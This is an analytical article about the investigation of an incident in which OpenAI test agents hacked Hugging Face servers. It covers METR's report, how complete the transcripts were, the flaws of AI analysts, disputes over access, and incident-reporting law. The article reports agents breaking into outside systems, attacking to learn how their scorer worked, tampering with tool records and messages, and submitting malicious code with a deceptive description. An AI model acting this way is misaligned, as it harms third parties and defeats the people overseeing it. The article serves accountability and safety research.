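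Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, the organisation that measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, investigated the agents' behaviour with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They did not examine OpenAI's response. In their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they state that they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that confirming its claims was outside their remit. OpenAI drew partly on their findings, so if the two reports agree on a point, a reader can't assume that two separate inquiries reached it.

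The end date has better support. OpenAI says the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. According to Wijk and colleagues, Hugging Face reports cutting off the intruders that same day, and the agents' transcripts show them losing access then. Hugging Face's evidence came from its own machines, which OpenAI did not run. Those machines would also be the best check on OpenAI's statement that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

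The accounts differ more on motive. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. OpenAI's August report also says the agents expected Hugging Face to hold useful models, datasets and solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers themselves. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve by the permitted method, and the agents wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained another way. The researchers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

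If the agents had been looking only for the answers, protecting the answers better might have been enough to prevent another incident. Agents trying to find out how they will be judged have a reason to attack anything that might contain the scoring program. But the conclusion about motive rests on the agents' written reasoning, which may not accurately explain why they acted.

### What the outside investigators could examine

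Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They spoke in some depth to nine of its researchers.

They also could not run the unreleased model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This presumably preserved the model as evidence and made another escape less likely, but it also ruled out experiments, such as giving the model solvable tasks to see whether it would still try to cheat.

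OpenAI set the scope of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July. The period formally began on 26 June, but Wijk and colleagues explain that nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, including which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they tried to conceal it. The scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's systems, which continued after 13 July.

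OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed the researchers to quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning verbatim, compared with more than 100 in their private report to OpenAI. They paraphrased some of the others. The researchers state on the first page that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust them on this, but if the statement is false, the researchers have at least put their names to it.

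### Were the transcripts complete?

The researchers had two main records. One was a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion.

To find out how much was missing from the transcripts, they picked messages at random from the board and had an AI model search the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. If the transcripts were complete, every message's author should have been in them. The table shows their results and OpenAI's, with exact 95% intervals calculated from the counts.

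| Check | Messages traced | Interval for the share covered |
|---|---|---|
| First search, messages about the attack | 3 of 15 | 4% to 48% |
| OpenAI's closer search for the same messages | 6 of 15 | 16% to 68% |
| OpenAI's larger sample | About 75 of 300 | 20% to 30% |
| Final set, author found | 99 of 100 | 94.6% to 99.97% |
| Final set, author and exact action found | 93 of 100 | 86% to 97% |

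The first sample was tiny, but it showed that the researchers' transcripts were far from complete. OpenAI's larger sample, which probably missed a few matches, indicated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI, the company under investigation, had chosen them. It then invited the researchers back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, bringing their total to about 1,300. This time it had selected every ExploitGym transcript from the period that mentioned the message board's location.

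In the final check, an AI analyst found the exact action behind 93 of the 100 messages, a likely author for six more, and no author for the last one. The categories in the report's breakdown add up to 101, so it may have counted one message twice. The researchers concluded that agents in their set had written "well over 95%" of the messages, and that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity because many of them were incomplete.

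The sample alone doesn't support "well over". With one untraced message in 100, up to 4.7% of all messages could lack an author in the set, so the lower bound on coverage is 95.3% at 95% confidence. Even if the analyst had traced all 100, the rule of three would have given a lower bound of 97%, and about 1,900 of the board's roughly 63,000 messages other than files could still have lacked an author in the set. To establish 99% coverage, the researchers would have needed to sample about 300 messages and trace all of them. They may have been more confident because OpenAI had selected the transcripts by a simple rule that they understood.

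A larger sample would still have come from the same message board, so it could not have included agents that only read messages or that communicated only by other routes. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had used other parts of Artifactory and some outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through Artifactory. The researchers thought this estimate was consistent with what they had seen but did not investigate it carefully. The final transcripts also came from a search for the board's location, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from both records.

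The result also depends on how well the AI analyst traces messages. On its first attempt, the analyst traced three of 15 messages. OpenAI's closer search traced six, so the analyst had missed at least half of the possible matches. The researchers improved the method before the final check. A wrong match, by contrast, would make the transcripts look more complete than they were.

The agents may have interfered with the records as well. About 7% of the transcripts held some altered tool records. All the cases the researchers found were small tests and easy to spot, but they could not rule out others. By 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator access to a group of computers that ran Artifactory, so they could have changed or deleted messages on the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The researchers found failed attempts to edit messages but no successful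 ones, and thought it unlikely that anyone had changed the board significantly. They had no transcripts from the later break-in to check this against. In October, METR argued in a post that developers should protect the tools they use to observe AI systems as carefully as their most critical security systems.

### Missing times and AI analysts

The transcripts gave approximate start and finish times for each agent, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the exact times soon enough. The researchers therefore looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between by assuming the steps were evenly spaced.

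They tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from the others. In about 139,000 tests, the typical error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours out. These figures probably understate the method's errors, because it can be tested only where an agent saw the clock, and agents tended to see it several times in quick succession. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, ten of which fell between known times. The estimates for those ten were within a few minutes of the exact times, but a sample that small is consistent with up to 26% of such estimates being worse.

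The estimated times are accurate enough to show that the message board began on 8 July and the attack on Hugging Face on 11 July, but often too coarse to show which of two agents had an idea first. If each estimate may be up to three minutes out, the order is certain only when the two are more than six minutes apart. One event appeared to predate the message board. The researchers suspect that the transcript was out of order, the time was wrong or the AI had misclassified the event.

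They needed AI analysts because many transcripts ran to millions of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that language models process, and three people could not have read even a few of them in six days. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. It searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour. One of these searches produced the figure of about 700 agents that took part in the attack.

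GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one incident, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission. According to The Indian Express, Wijk described the AI analysis as, above all, "very credulous".

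Such errors matter more for some findings than for others. If GPT-5.6 Sol had misread a tenth of the transcripts at random, the attack would still have involved hundreds of agents. But the researchers also found little evidence that agents had tried to deceive people, and a sympathetic reader that failed to recognise deception would have produced the same result. The researchers acknowledge that they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them. A reader from another company, or planted examples of deception like the planted failures used to test a checker, would have shown how much deception GPT-5.6 Sol missed.

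### The dispute over access

One of the strongest criticisms came from Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, which was one of the organisations involved. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened, "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the break-in to OpenAI's own systems was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem.

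Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, disagreed that trade secrets require such limits. She said assessors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also care about intellectual property.

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, METR proposed that independent researchers should lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with broad access that included running the models and analysing training data. Shortly afterwards, it accepted terms from OpenAI that included neither kind of access.

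Wijk and colleagues answer the criticism in a footnote. They write that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say these considerations affected decisions they made while writing, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive claims, and add that OpenAI was forthcoming and shared further data when they asked. OpenAI said the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would use what it had learned to support future investigations better.

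The footnote is unusually candid and supports much of the critics' point. An investigator who needs the company's permission to return has a reason to choose milder words, even if every fact in the report is correct. But OpenAI did not have to invite the team back after the team reported that most of the transcripts were missing, and the final report is much better because it did. The report also describes its limitations in enough detail for readers to do the calculations above. The terms did more damage by excluding whole subjects, including the later break-in, than by softening the conclusions.

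Terms have since improved, though unevenly. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. The METR employees may publish assessments of risks and incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model design.

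On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons, and that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.

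In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised. According to the post, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

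That last rule would matter a great deal after an incident, because evidence of what a company knew often comes from its staff, as it did at Cruise. Under Apollo's terms, an assessor who heard from an engineer that managers had ignored a warning would need either OpenAI's confirmation or a document. The right to report a refusal is useful because readers would know something was missing, although not what it was.

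### Who controlled the evidence

| | Main record | Who held it | How outsiders got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Video from the car | Cruise | The DMV asked for it after another agency mentioned the dragging |
| Tesla | Data recorded around the crash | Tesla, with remains on a chip in the car | The plaintiffs had the chip decoded |
| OpenAI | Agents' transcripts and message board | OpenAI | OpenAI invited researchers to its offices |

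Cruise and Tesla had to change their accounts when someone outside the company learned something that contradicted those accounts. OpenAI's staff worked out for themselves that their agents were responsible, but Hugging Face had its own logs and had already reported the intrusion. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's systems, no other company would have had a record of it. The outside researchers did not investigate the attack on OpenAI's systems.

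Sealing the logs would have helped with some of these problems. If Tesla's servers had sent an outsider a hash of each crash file when it arrived, the plaintiffs could have proved in 2019 that the file existed, though they would still have needed a court to make Tesla hand it over. Cruise's video was genuine, and sealing it would not have made anyone describe the dragging. If OpenAI had filed a dated claim that its test agents could not communicate with one another, the 27 June alert would have shown that the claim was false two weeks before the attack.

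Article 73 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

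That last rule addresses a conflict that arises after a failure. Engineers want to fix the fault at once, but the fix can destroy the evidence. OpenAI was right to preserve the storage when it shut down the compromised Artifactory server on 5 July. However, Article 73 would not forbid a provider from altering the system after informing the authorities, and it doesn't expressly require an untouched copy, so an authority that wants one has to ask for it quickly.

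A reporting deadline doesn't guarantee a complete report either. Cruise met a much shorter deadline but left out the dragging. It faced consequences for the omission because the DMV and NHTSA could compare the report with the video. Under Article 73, an authority would need the same access to logs, and staff who could read them. Three experts with $400,000 worth of computing could not adequately analyze the OpenAI transcripts, and few national regulators could have done better in six days.

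Article 73 would probably not have covered any of these incidents, even if they had happened in Europe after it took effect. Like the Act's logging duties, it does not apply directly to cars, and OpenAI's research model was never on the market. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but does not bar them from altering the system first. In the United States, Suhas Subramanyam, a member of Congress who wants reporting to be mandatory, said in an interview quoted by The Indian Express that he believed the OpenAI incident was unprecedented. He said he could not know for sure, because companies report such incidents only if they choose to.
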